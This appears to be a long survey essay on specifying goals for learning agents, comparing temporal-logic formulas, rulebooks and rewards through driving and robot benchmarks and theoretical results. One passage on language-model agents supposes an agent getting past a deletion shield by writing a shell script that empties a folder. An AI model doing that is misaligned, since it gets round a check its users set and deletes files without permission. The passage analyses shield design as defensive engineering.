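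The reward is still rare because the agent earns it only by satisfying the formula, so Olivieri and colleagues reuse failed runs. If a robot delivers a box to the wrong place, the algorithm also treats the run as a success at the task of delivering it there. The algorithm also replays each experience as if the machine had been in a different state. In continuous-control tests, combining the two techniques worked better than using the second alone. As in Hau and Abate's work, the agent has no objective besides satisfying the formula.

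### Policies for formulas they have never seen

All these methods train a policy for a specification that the designer fixes in advance. A warehouse manager may want to change the rules every morning, but retraining each time would be slow. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) test policies that take an LTL formula as input, so one policy can be used for many formulas.

The benchmark has 19 variants of its environments. In the simplest, an agent moves around a grid of letters. In the others, a simulated robot drives or walks among coloured zones, or a robot arm moves between coloured regions. A typical formula requires the robot to reach blue and then green without touching yellow. Guo and colleagues compared five methods on familiar formulas, drawn from the training distribution, and on new ones from outside it. The table gives the share of 500 runs that satisfied the formula.

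| Method | Letters: familiar → new | Zones: familiar → new | Arm: familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

LTL2Action, the weakest method, feeds the structure of the whole remaining formula into a neural network, and a new formula may have a structure that was absent from the network's training. GenZ-LTL, the strongest, gives the policy only its current subgoal, such as "reach blue while avoiding yellow", so a long new formula becomes a sequence of short, familiar tasks.

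GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint, while GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold that is difficult to set. This difference matters more on tasks with no end. When agents on the letter grid had to keep revisiting several letters while avoiding others, they broke the avoidance rule in 56% of runs with GCRL-LTL, 37% with DeepLTL and 3% with GenZ-LTL. Even 3% is high for a property that should always hold, so it would make sense to add a shield where engineers can build one.

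GenZ-LTL's results are impressive, but they come from Guo and colleagues, who developed the method, so a comparison by another group would be useful. The new formulas also rearrange letters and colours that the agents have already encountered. A formula with an unfamiliar colour, such as "purple", would be a harder test, which Guo and colleagues leave to future work. Success rates also fell when several robots had to cooperate. On tasks such as meeting in the same zone, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69% of runs, and the other two methods tested succeeded in 44% and 51%. None of the three had trained with more than one robot.

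SpecRLBench doesn't test a formula together with a separate objective, because its default reward is zero. The nearest measure is the number of steps an agent takes, counted only for successful runs. LTL2Action takes the fewest steps on familiar formulas in the letter grid, 6.5 against 6.8 for GenZ-LTL, but it fails on 41% of runs and may simply have succeeded on the shorter tasks. A benchmark for combined specifications would need to compare objective values on the same formulas from the same starting positions.

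### Agents that use language models

The experiments above involve simulated robots, vehicles, games and control systems, and none of the agents is built on a language model. Shielding would be the simplest of these methods to apply to language-model agents, because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The software in the previous section that blocks every deletion until the user confirms is a small shield.

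The difficult part is recognising a deletion. If the agent can delete files only through one tool, the shield can check each call to that tool. If it can also run shell commands, it might write a script that empties a folder, and a shield that checks only calls to the delete tool would let the script run. The shield's proof would still be correct, but its model of the environment would be wrong. Engineers could restrict the agent to a fixed set of tools, which would make the model accurate but might prevent the agent from completing some tasks.

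Suppose the developers train the agent to finish as many tasks as possible and let the shield replace each blocked deletion with a request for confirmation. If the objective doesn't penalize those requests, the agent has no reason to avoid attempting needless deletions, and the user has to deal with the interruptions. The developers could add a penalty for each request. If the penalty is too large, the agent may leave files in place that the user wanted it to remove, but the shield still prevents it from deleting any without permission.

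## Do combined specifications agree with human judgement?

On the wet road, a rulebook that gives clearance the highest priority ranks the swerve above the close pass, as most drivers presumably would. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected human judgements on many such choices to see how far this agreement extends. Chang and colleagues later used the same data to test the ScenicRules rulebook.

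### Sixty-five judges and 1,682 pairs

Helou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, built 92 traffic scenarios and simulated several different drives through each, 576 in all. They recruited 65 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. To qualify, they had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving in North America and pass a test on easy pairs. The participants made 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

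The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into one score per drive. If drives x and y have scores s and u, the model predicts that a person prefers x with probability s/(s + u), so people should choose a drive with a score of 3 over a drive with a score of 1 three times in four. Helou and colleagues treat the higher-scoring drive as the right answer. The median annotator agreed with these answers 84.1% of the time.

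Some pairs were much harder to judge than others. More than 90% of annotators chose the same drive on 763 pairs, while the majority was at most 70% on 326. Only about 4% of the drives broke none of the 14 rules, so people were nearly always choosing between drives that had each broken at least one.

The setting is narrow, though. The weather is always sunny, other road users never react to the car, and there are no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Helou and colleagues add that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation, and that their videos don't always show clearly whether the car hit something.

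### Ranked rules against trained models

Experts wrote a rulebook for the 14 rules without seeing the data. It left 118 pairs incomparable, mostly because it didn't rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right, so Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree, trained on the data, for those pairs. They also trained several models to predict people's choices from the violation scores alone. These included logistic regression, which here amounts to a weighted sum of the scores with learnt weights, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

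Chang and colleagues tested their own rulebook, on a task where random guessing would score 50%, with the rule groups in this order: safety-critical, road compliance, safety-enhancing, social interpretability, precautionary.

| Model | What it learnt from people's choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Everything | 82.3 ± 2.4% |
| ScenicRules rulebook, tuned | Thresholds inside the rules | 81.8 ± 2.0% |
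| ScenicRules rulebook | Nothing | 80.9 ± 1.8% |
| Logistic regression | The weights | 79.1 ± 2.5% |
| Earlier rulebook with decision tree | How to decide the incomparable pairs | 78.4 ± 2.8% |

The differences are small. The 1.4-point gap between the random forest and the untuned ScenicRules rulebook is about 24 pairs, which is within the margins in the table. The rulebook did about as well as the best weighted sum that logistic regression could learn, even though nobody fitted its ranking to the data, which is a good result for rulebooks.

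"Nothing" may slightly overstate the independence. Chang and colleagues took some of their rules from the Reasonable Crowd paper, which had already reported where its own rules went wrong. Wongpiromsarn worked on both projects.

An agreement rate also counts every mistake equally. In one pair of drives, the car hits a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. The experts' rulebook and 29 of 34 annotators ranked hitting the vehicle as better, but logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. Helou and colleagues say the rulebook arguably beats even the random forest on safety, and I agree that this one error matters more than a few points of average agreement.

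### Is 84% a ceiling?

Chang and colleagues attribute a significant part of their rulebook's 20% disagreement to differences between people, and cite the 84% median as evidence. People do differ, but a model could score above 84%. The right answers come from the whole crowd, so a model that predicted the crowd perfectly would score 100%.

In the earlier study, the experts' rulebook with its decision tree was wrong on 13% of the pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed. That is about 100 pairs, or roughly a quarter of all its errors. The random forest used the same 14 scores and was wrong on fewer than 7% of those pairs. About three-quarters of the annotators also matched the crowd better than this rulebook did, although each annotator has a slight advantage because their own votes count towards the right answers. There is no breakdown by annotator agreement for the ScenicRules rulebook,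 but some of its errors are probably faults in the rulebook too.

Strict priority between rules causes some of the disagreements. In one pair, one drive passes much too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The experts ranked staying on the correct side above clearance on the right, so their rulebook favours the close pass. All 14 annotators chose the other drive. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of the higher rule if it falls below a threshold learnt from data. Like the cut-off for clearance, this threshold creates no cycles in the ranking if it applies to each drive separately.

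### Tuned thresholds and tuned priorities

Chang and colleagues tuned the thresholds in order, starting with the top rule, and for each one kept the value that best matched people's judgements out of several they tried. They split the data five ways, as the earlier study did, and tested each model on scenarios absent from its training data. The comparison is therefore fair, though the rise from 80.9% to 81.8% is small.

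They also looked for the best order of the rule groups in each scenario separately. Agreement rose to 85.1% when they allowed swaps only between neighbouring groups, and to 86.0% when they allowed any swap. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context.

These two figures probably don't come from held-out data. The software's documentation, ScenicRules' *Evaluation against Human Preferences*, describes optimising both thresholds and priorities on a training split, but the paper describes no split for the scenario-by-scenario orders. The five-way split couldn't have been used, because it puts each scenario entirely in either the training or the test data, so a test scenario would have had no training pairs from which to learn its own order. The 86.0% also equals the best result from an exhaustive search over all orders, which suggests that the search and the score used the same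 pairs.

Each scenario has only about 18 pairs, so chance alone could produce much of the gain. With the safety-critical group fixed at the top, there are 24 possible orders, so the search has 23 new ones to try. Suppose a new order reverses the verdict on four pairs and has an even chance of being right about each. It beats the old order if it gets three or four of them right, which happens in 5 cases out of 16. The improvement of 5 points is about 84 pairs, less than one per scenario.

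The figure is more useful as an upper limit on agreement. Even when the order is chosen for each scenario to best fit people's answers, the rulebook's results differ from those answers on 14% of pairs. Reordering these groups can't remove that disagreement, so it must have other causes, such as the formulas, missing rules or noise in human choices.

### Rewriting a formula

Chang and colleagues tested the formulas by rewriting them in three ways, one at a time, and comparing each version with the original rulebook, which scored 80.97% on the full dataset. The last column counts the pairs for which a different rule decided the comparison.

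| Rule | Original | Alternative | Agreement | Preferences changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle clearance | Score the largest shortfall | Add up all the shortfalls | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Vehicle clearance | Sort vehicles into front, left and right by the car's future path | Sort them by the direction the car is facing | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side of the road | The whole car must be on the correct side | Only its centre must be | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

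The seemingly small change to the correct-side rule shifts agreement with human judgement by 2 points, almost as much as the gap between the two research groups' entire rulebooks. A car 2 m wide with half a metre over the line breaks the original formula but satisfies the alternative. Both are "always" formulas, and an engineer could defend either as a translation of "stay on the correct side of the road".

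Sorting vehicles by the car's heading instead of its future path changed few preferences but changed the deciding rule in 15% of pairs. For example, when a car about to turn left faces a parked van, the van is in front of the car by heading but on its right by future path. Passing too close breaks the front-clearance rule under one version and the right-clearance rule under the other. The same drive may be preferred either way, but the engineer's explanation changes. Supporters of rulebooks value them largely because they make decisions easy to explain, so agreement on the preferred drive alone isn't enough.

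These results suggest that the temporal-logic formula in a specification is open to argument, although designers often treat only the weights and scores that way. The two rewrites that changed when a formula is true had larger effects than the one that changed only a violation score. Three rewrites are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a designer should test alternative versions of a formula before relying on it.

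### The comfort rules had no judges

Chang and colleagues left the progress rule and the three comfort rules out of the comparison with human judgement because of the dataset's limitations. All three comfort rules are objective functions, so the comparison covered at most two of the five objectives in ScenicRules, lane keeping and lane centring. The 80.9% result therefore provides evidence mainly about ranked temporal-logic formulas, and little about formulas combined with objectives.

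They reply that the missing rules have the lowest priority, so including them would not reduce the score. This is essentially right. Censi and colleagues proved that a rule added at the bottom of the priority order can't reverse a strict preference, so it could lower the score only where the existing rules tie and the evaluation gives some credit for the tie.

But the same defence would work for almost any rule. Adding a rule at the bottom of the order that rewarded jerk would barely change the score. The defence supports the 80.9% score, but it gives no reason to think that people accept the comfort rules or their place in the order.

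Some evidence hints that combined specifications might not agree with human judgement. Helou and colleagues found that their specification lacked rules about comfort and giving way at crosswalks, which it needed to describe the driving people wanted. If comfort influenced people's choices between drives that also differed on other rules, a comfort rule at the bottom of the priority order can't reproduce those choices.

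### Who closed the gap?

In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ScenicRules order puts clearance above predictability, so it favours an evasive manoeuvre such as a lane change, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues explain that the pedestrians, not the car, caused the loss of clearance, and suggest that future rules distinguish between the two causes.

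The annotators gave no reasons, so this explanation is a guess. Helou and colleagues describe a similar pair of drives. In one, the car changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians off the road, and none of 14 annotators preferred that drive. The researchers concluded that the required distance was too large. Annotators may also dislike sudden lane changes. Helou and colleagues recommend asking future annotators to comment on each choice, which would help separate these explanations.

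If responsibility is the reason, it would be better to split the clearance rule by cause, as Censi and colleagues did with the collision rule, than to swap the groups. The tuned order for this scenario puts predictability above clearance, which would also excuse a car that drove too close to someone standing still. A rulebook can express responsibility if someone can write the formula for it.

That formula is hard to write. Suppose the required distance is 2 m, and a car and a pedestrian start 3 m apart. Each moves 1 m towards the other, which leaves a gap of 1 m. If either had stayed still, the gap would have been 2 m and nobody would have broken the rule. Asking whose movement caused the violation therefore doesn't single out either one, so the designer has to ask who had the right of way.

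### Putting traffic law into logic

Researchers have translated parts of traffic law into temporal logic. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes formulas for safe following distance and overtaking, based on German law and the Vienna Convention, and later work on right of way at junctions. Other researchers have used deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, to represent laws that a driver may sometimes break with good reason. Encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for motorways.

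Some of the difficulty comes from the wording of the law, which may require only a "sufficient" distance. An STL formula needs a number of metres or seconds, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one. Manas and colleagues stress that legal experts should check such thresholds.

Converting even a simple law into code is "significantly more complicated than one thought", Woodrow Hartzog said in Stanford CIS's *If you hate red-light cameras, you’ll really hate speeding ticket robots*. He and Greg Conti presented an experiment on speed limits, which look easier to encode because the law itself contains the number. They presented it at a Stanford conference in 2013 under the title *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre reports that 52 programmers, working separately, each received the speeds that a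 sensor had recorded during an hour-long commute and wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets.

If a car exceeds the limit for ten minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, a program could count one violation or 600. The formula `G (speed ≤ limit)` avoids the count, but scoring the violation raises a similar problem, because the speed limit doesn't determine which score is right. Suppose one car is 2 km/h over the limit for ten minutes and another is 20 km/h over for five seconds. The first car is far worse if the score is time above the limit (600 seconds against 5), but the second is far worse if the score is the square of the largest excess, which ScenicRules uses (400 against 4).

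Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that some vagueness in enforcement is worth keeping because people judge context better than automated systems do. They write about punishing drivers rather than controlling cars, but a temporal-logic formula that encodes a speed limit removes the same discretion. A rulebook restores some of it by letting a car break the limit to satisfy a more important rule, though only for reasons its designers thought to include.

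### Who should decide?

Censi and colleagues wanted regulation to settle the main priorities. They also suggest that cars could learn values such as the minimum clearance from local driving data, since the safety rules at the top would stay fixed. The rewriting test shows a weakness in this division of labour. A regulator could fix the order of every rule and still leave the manufacturer to define "the wrong side of the road", and that definition alone changed 69 preferences.

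A crowd's judgement isn't obviously a reliable standard either. All 65 annotators were experienced drivers in North America, and people who mostly walk or cycle might have been less willing to blame the pedestrians. Five of the 34 people who compared the two collisions chose the drive that hit the pedestrian, perhaps because the video was unclear.

Human choices seem better suited to finding bad formulas than to setting priorities. In another pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred one drive near pedestrians on the road, although the experts' formula gave it the larger clearance violation. The car in the other drive was going much faster, and the formula hadn't given speed enough weight. An engineer who sees that result knows which rule to examine and can fix it without reordering the rules.

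## What is gained and lost by using a single formalism?

A rulebook's designers must define every rule, score its violations and rank it against the others. They could avoid much of this work by writing a single reward or a single temporal-logic formula, and both options have serious supporters.

### The case for one number

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward that the agent receives as it acts. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues combine this with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both claims are true, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

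In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the related claim that all the abilities associated with intelligence serve to maximise reward. They argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They preferred a general method to methods with several objectives, which they regarded as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this in reply.

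A single reward has practical advantages even if the hypothesis is false. Nearly every learning algorithm accepts one. The reward ranks every pair of runs, so an agent always has something to aim for, even on the wet road where no manoeuvre satisfies both formulas. A large gain can also outweigh a tiny violation, which is sometimes what people want. For example, Helou and colleagues' annotators preferred straying slightly over the centreline to passing very close.

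Designers don't have to write the reward themselves if people can judge attempts at the task, because a model can learn a reward from those judgements. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) mentions a simulated agent that learnt to do backflips this way. Few people could write a temporal-logic formula for a good backflip.

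### When is one number enough?

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a reward can represent. They start from a designer's preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. They prove that a reward and a discount factor that may vary from step to step can reproduce these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

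| Condition | What it requires | A specification that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | A rulebook that leaves two runs incomparable |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go in circles | "Prefer the run that scores better on more rules" |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better | "Minimise energy use, but stay clear with probability at least 0.9" |
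| Continuity | If x is better than y and y is better than z, some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y | Clearance strictly above jerk |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | "Pass people on the same side every time, whichever side it is" |

The designers' preferences for the warehouse robot violate independence. With a required probability of 0.9, they prefer the coin toss between its two routes (0.9 at a cost of 7) to the fast route (0.8 at a cost of 4). If the robot must take the safe route on half its trips, using the coin toss for the other half gives an overall probability of 0.95 at a cost of 8.5, while using the fast route gives 0.9 at a cost of 7. Both plans now meet the requirement, so the designers prefer the fast route for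 its lower cost. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems can violate both independence and continuity.

Strict priority breaks continuity because no gain in a lower-priority objective can make up for any loss in a higher one. Suppose one drive is rough but certain to keep its distance, while another is smooth but has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing too close. Designers who put expected clearance violation strictly first have to choose the rough drive, even if the chance falls to one in a trillion. Continuity requires that the smooth drive be just as good at some small enough chance above zero. Most people seem to agree with continuity here, since they accept a small risk every time they get into a car.

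The fifth condition fails when the value of an action depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot patrols two corridors in turn and should pass people on the left in both or on the right in both. A reward that depends only on the current step can assign four values, one for each side in each corridor. Together, the two acceptable policies collect each value once per round, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it scales down the second corridor's values equally for every policy. A reward machine that records the last side solves the problem, and the formula `(G left) or (G right)`, applied to the moments when the robot passes someone, expresses the requirement directly.

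Attitudes to risk can also require memory. In another of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first number. The designer can solve this by adding that number to the state, so the example is a weaker objection to rewards than it first seems.

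*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can represent only goals that involve no incomparable or incommensurable values, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. But a supporter of rewards could reply that a goal involving such values is a bad goal. Subramani and colleagues raise this question but don't settle it.

The reply is persuasive for one person's preferences but less so for specifications, because the conditions for rational choice were never meant for documents that several parties negotiate. A regulator might set the 0.9 limit because a company left to itself would give up too much safety to save energy. The limit then defines what the company may do, and nobody has to believe that 0.9 is acceptable while 0.899 is not, however much energy it would save. A law that leaves two rules unranked may reflect an agreement to let manufacturers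 decide which takes priority.

### Weights for the stalled vehicle

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer has to find it. The obvious approach for the car and the stalled vehicle is to use a weighted sum of clearance violations (c), lane-keeping violations (l) and total jerk (j). The last two rows of the table show what happens if braking on a different surface doubles A's jerk from 30 to 60. The final column covers the wet road, where the car can't stop in time and A isn't available.

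| Weights on c, l and j | A (brakes) | B (swerves) | C (drives on) | Lowest total | Lowest total without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | C | C |
| 5, 4, 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | A | C |
| 6, 4, 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | A | B |
| 6, 4, 0.1, A's jerk is 60 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 | B | B |
| 11, 9, 0.1, A's jerk is 60 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 | A | B |

With weights of 1 on clearance, 1 on lane keeping and 0.1 on jerk, the car selects C, the near collision. It selects A if the clearance weight exceeds 4.5 and the lane-keeping weight exceeds 3. Weights of 5 and 4 meet both conditions but still select C on the wet road, where the clearance weight must also exceed the lane-keeping weight by more than 1.5. A designer who tuned the weights on dry roads would have no reason to notice this. If A's jerk rises to 60, the thresholds for A rise to 9.5 and 8, and the weights that worked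 before make the car swerve when it could have stopped.

Fixed weights can reproduce a strict priority if scores on the lower rules have an upper limit and any two different scores on a higher rule differ by at least some minimum amount. Suppose total jerk never exceeds 100, the car never strays more than 2 m from its lane, and the software records lane deviation and clearance to the nearest 0.1 m. With a jerk weight of 0.1, jerk can contribute at most 10, so the lane weight must exceed 100 for the smallest lane violation to outweigh it. If the designer picks 101, lane deviation and jerk can together contribute up to 212, so the clearance weight must exceed 2,120.

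The first condition fails if a run can last indefinitely and accumulate unlimited jerk. The second usually fails under uncertainty, even if the software rounds every distance, because two policies' collision probabilities can differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Weights that work for every recorded run may therefore rank policies in the wrong order.

Chang and colleagues report that nuPlan and NAVSIM, two widely used driving benchmarks for planning software, combine measures such as collision avoidance, clearance, progress and comfort into a single weighted score. They accept that the weights reflect relative importance to some extent, but object that weighting doesn't make priorities explicit.

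If a driving benchmark's score is a plain weighted average, enough progress and comfort can make up for a collision. A benchmark can prevent this by multiplying the whole score by zero after a collision, but then a light scrape and a full-speed crash both score zero. The multiplier works like a temporal-logic property at the top of the specification, which also doesn't distinguish minor violations from severe ones.

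A good average score can also hide how the benchmark trades one measure off against another. If two planners score 80 and 78, the gap could come from smoother driving or from fewer close passes, and a reader has to check the separate measures to find out.

### The case for formulas alone

One advantage of temporal logic is that a formula needs no weights and no rule for trading metres of clearance against jerk. `G (clearance ≥ 1)` means the same thing whatever else the specification contains, and an inspector can check a recording to decide whether the car complied. Shao argues that people often think of desired behaviour in qualitative, high-level terms, and that LTL can express many such tasks, including reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, sequences of conditional tasks, and tasks that repeat forever.

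Formulas also make it easier to extend a specification. Suppose engineers have proved that a controller satisfies ten formulas and a customer asks for an eleventh. They only have to check the new one, because joining it to the others with "and" can't invalidate the existing proofs. If the controller fails the new check, they know which requirement to work on. Adding an eleventh term to a weighted sum can change which controller is best, so they would have to repeat the optimisation, and the new best controller might do worse on the first ten terms.

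For a safety property in a finite model, engineers can prove that every run satisfies the property or build a shield that enforces it, but a high average reward does not guarantee that every run satisfies it.

### When no run satisfies the formula

All these advantages disappear once every option violates the formula. On the wet road, no manoeuvre satisfies "c and l". If the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it, every policy scores zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that steers into the stalled vehicle. Robustness would give the agent something to improve, but B and C still tie on it.

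Such conflicts can also arise in ordinary driving. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a speed limit of 65 mph on which most people drive at 80. An autonomous car can obey the limit or match the traffic, and either choice might increase the risk of an accident. She argues that a single formula that joins all the requirements can't represent their unequal importance.

A designer can sometimes write the priority into the formula as an exception:

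`G (clearance ≥ 1) and (can_stop implies G inside_lane)`

This requires the car to stay in its lane only if it can stop, so A satisfies the formula on a dry road and B satisfies it on the wet road. This works well for a single conflict, but 19 rules have 171 pairs that might conflict, and some situations involve three or more rules at once. The designer would have to foresee each conflict and describe when it occurs, whereas a rulebook handles it with the priorities it already contains.

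Another option is to write several formulas and try them in order, satisfying "c and l" if possible and otherwise c. This also selects B on the wet road, but the list is a small rulebook rather than a single formula. Each rule scores 0 or 1, and the list still can't express that passing 0.9 m from the vehicle is better than hitting it.

### Why some formulas can't be learnt from samples

Logic has another disadvantage when an agent must learn by trial and error. A common guarantee in reinforcement-learning theory is that an algorithm is "probably approximately correct", meaning that after a known number of samples it will, with high probability, have found a nearly optimal policy. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee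 in every environment if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. Neither "eventually reach the dock" nor "never collide" meets this condition. Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved a weaker version at about the same time.

The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In both, an agent can pull one of two levers. Each pull of the good lever takes the agent to its goal with probability p, and each pull of the bad lever traps it forever with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The left lever is the good one in the first environment, and the right lever is the good one in the second.

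An agent that always pulls the good lever reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that always pulls the bad lever never does. But the agent has no evidence about which lever is which until a pull has some effect. If each pull has an effect with probability at most p, the chance that the agent has seen any effect after N pulls is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is one in a million, this bound is about 1% after 10,000 pulls, so in at least about 99% of cases the agent can only guess.

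If δ is the acceptable probability of failing to find a nearly optimal policy, the number of samples must be at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this gives 161 samples when p is 0.01, 1,609 when p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues show how to build a similar pair of environments for any LTL formula that has no fixed deadline. In their tests of several published learning algorithms, the number of samples needed grew as p fell, consistent with the theorem.

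Discounted rewards avoid the problem by giving almost no weight to the distant future. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. When p is one in a million, even the good lever has an expected return of only about 0.0001. An agent that picks the bad lever is therefore within about 0.0001 of the best possible return, which counts as nearly optimal. This guarantee is correct but of little use to a designer who needs the robot to reach its goal.

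Yang and colleagues list several ways round the theorem. The designer can add a deadline, such as "reach the dock within 100 steps". It also helps to know a lower limit on p, or how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. Alternatively, an algorithm can report the best guarantee it finds in the time available, though it may find none. For most engineering tasks, a deadline seems the natural choice, because a robot that takes a million steps to dock is useless.

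### A translation into average reward

Another response is to turn the formula into a reward and use standard learning methods. Alur, Bansal and colleagues showed that no translation into discounted rewards preserves the best policies for every LTL formula. They left open whether a translation into average reward per step could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gave such a translation in 2024.

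In one of the paper's examples, an average-reward objective needs a reward machine to specify that a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit has no effect on an endless average, so a car that visits once and then drives around forever has the same average reward as one that never visits. Rewards for individual steps therefore can't separate success from failure. A reward machine can separate them by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 per step for as long as the count is exactly one.

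The general version has to work in an unknown environment. The machine records every transition the agent has experienced and uses the record to find loops in which the agent could stay forever while satisfying the formula. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows such a loop. If the agent leaves the loop, the reward stops until the agent discovers a transition not in the record.

The record may be incomplete, so a loop may look acceptable only because a rare transition hasn't happened yet. But an agent that keeps repeating the loop will eventually take that transition, with probability 1, and the machine will then update its record. As a result, a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and the best policies reach the same value on both measures. A policy that is nearly optimal for the reward is therefore also nearly optimal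 for the formula.

The memory requirement is severe, since 20 possible transitions already give more than a million possible records. If engineers know in advance which transitions are possible, even if they don't know the probabilities, a machine about the size of the formula's automaton is enough.

The learning method solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities sum to at most about 1.64, which bounds the expected number of failed rounds. From some round onwards, every policy the method produces is optimal. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because nobody can tell when that round has arrived.

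Average rewards have the same limitation as LTL, since no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal average after a known number of samples in every environment. The difficulty comes from the infinite time horizon rather than from logic. Translating a formula into an average reward also leaves no room for a separate objective. If the designer subtracts a small penalty for jerk from the reward, the average no longer measures only the probability of satisfying the formula, and the designer has to choose weights again.

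### Which goals can each formalism express?

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying a goal for a learning agent. They say one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The table covers the most relevant formalisms, and some of the examples are theirs, adapted to cars and robots.

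| Formalism | How it ranks policies | Something it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Expected discounted sum of rewards for single steps | Pass on the same side every time, whichever side it is |
| Reward machines | The same, but rewards also depend on the machine's state | A sudden jump in value between "never" and "very rarely" |
| LTL | Probability that the formula holds | A strict order of three certain outcomes |
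| Limit-average rewards | Long-run average reward per step | A difference that affects only the start of a run |
| Any function of whole traces | Expected value of a number assigned to each trace | "At least 90% of runs, with no credit for more" |
| Several rewards, with a function that combines their expected totals | Value of that function | Some lexicographic orders |
| Several rewards, with any complete ranking of their expected totals | That ranking | A preference between policies that differ only in states they never visit |

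Some of these formalisms contain others. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. Functions of whole traces contain both of these and LTL, because an LTL formula assigns 1 or 0 to each trace. The formalisms in the last two rows contain functions of whole traces, and the last row can express everything that the row above it can. But reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards can each express something that the other two can't.

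A single LTL formula can't rank three manoeuvres, A, B and C, in order of preference if the outcome of each is certain, because it can only sort them into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. A reward function can rank them easily.

The reverse limitation is that a discounted reward can't distinguish a tiny risk from no risk as sharply as a temporal-logic formula can. Suppose a car that drives for ever has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision at each step. The probability that it never collides is 0, whereas for a car with no chance of a collision it is 1. With a penalty of 1 per collision and a discount factor of 0.99, the two cars' expected returns differ by only 0.0001. The jump from 0 to 1 is useful when the purpose is to separate perfect safety from everything else, but over an endless run the formula "never collides" also ranks a car that crashes once in a million steps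 equal to one that crashes every minute.

A rulebook with a total order belongs in the last row if its scores add up step by step and it compares policies by their expected totals. Subramani and colleagues prove that this formalism includes lexicographic orders that no single number can represent. A rulebook that leaves outcomes incomparable fits none of the 17 formalisms, because their study assumes that a specification ranks every pair of policies.

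Subramani and colleagues also cite Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who showed in 2023 that Markov rewards can't express some multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. A modal task depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as requiring a robot to "always be able to get back to the dock". An LTL formula can't state this directly either, because it describes one run at a time, and the robot may be able to return without ever doing so in that run.

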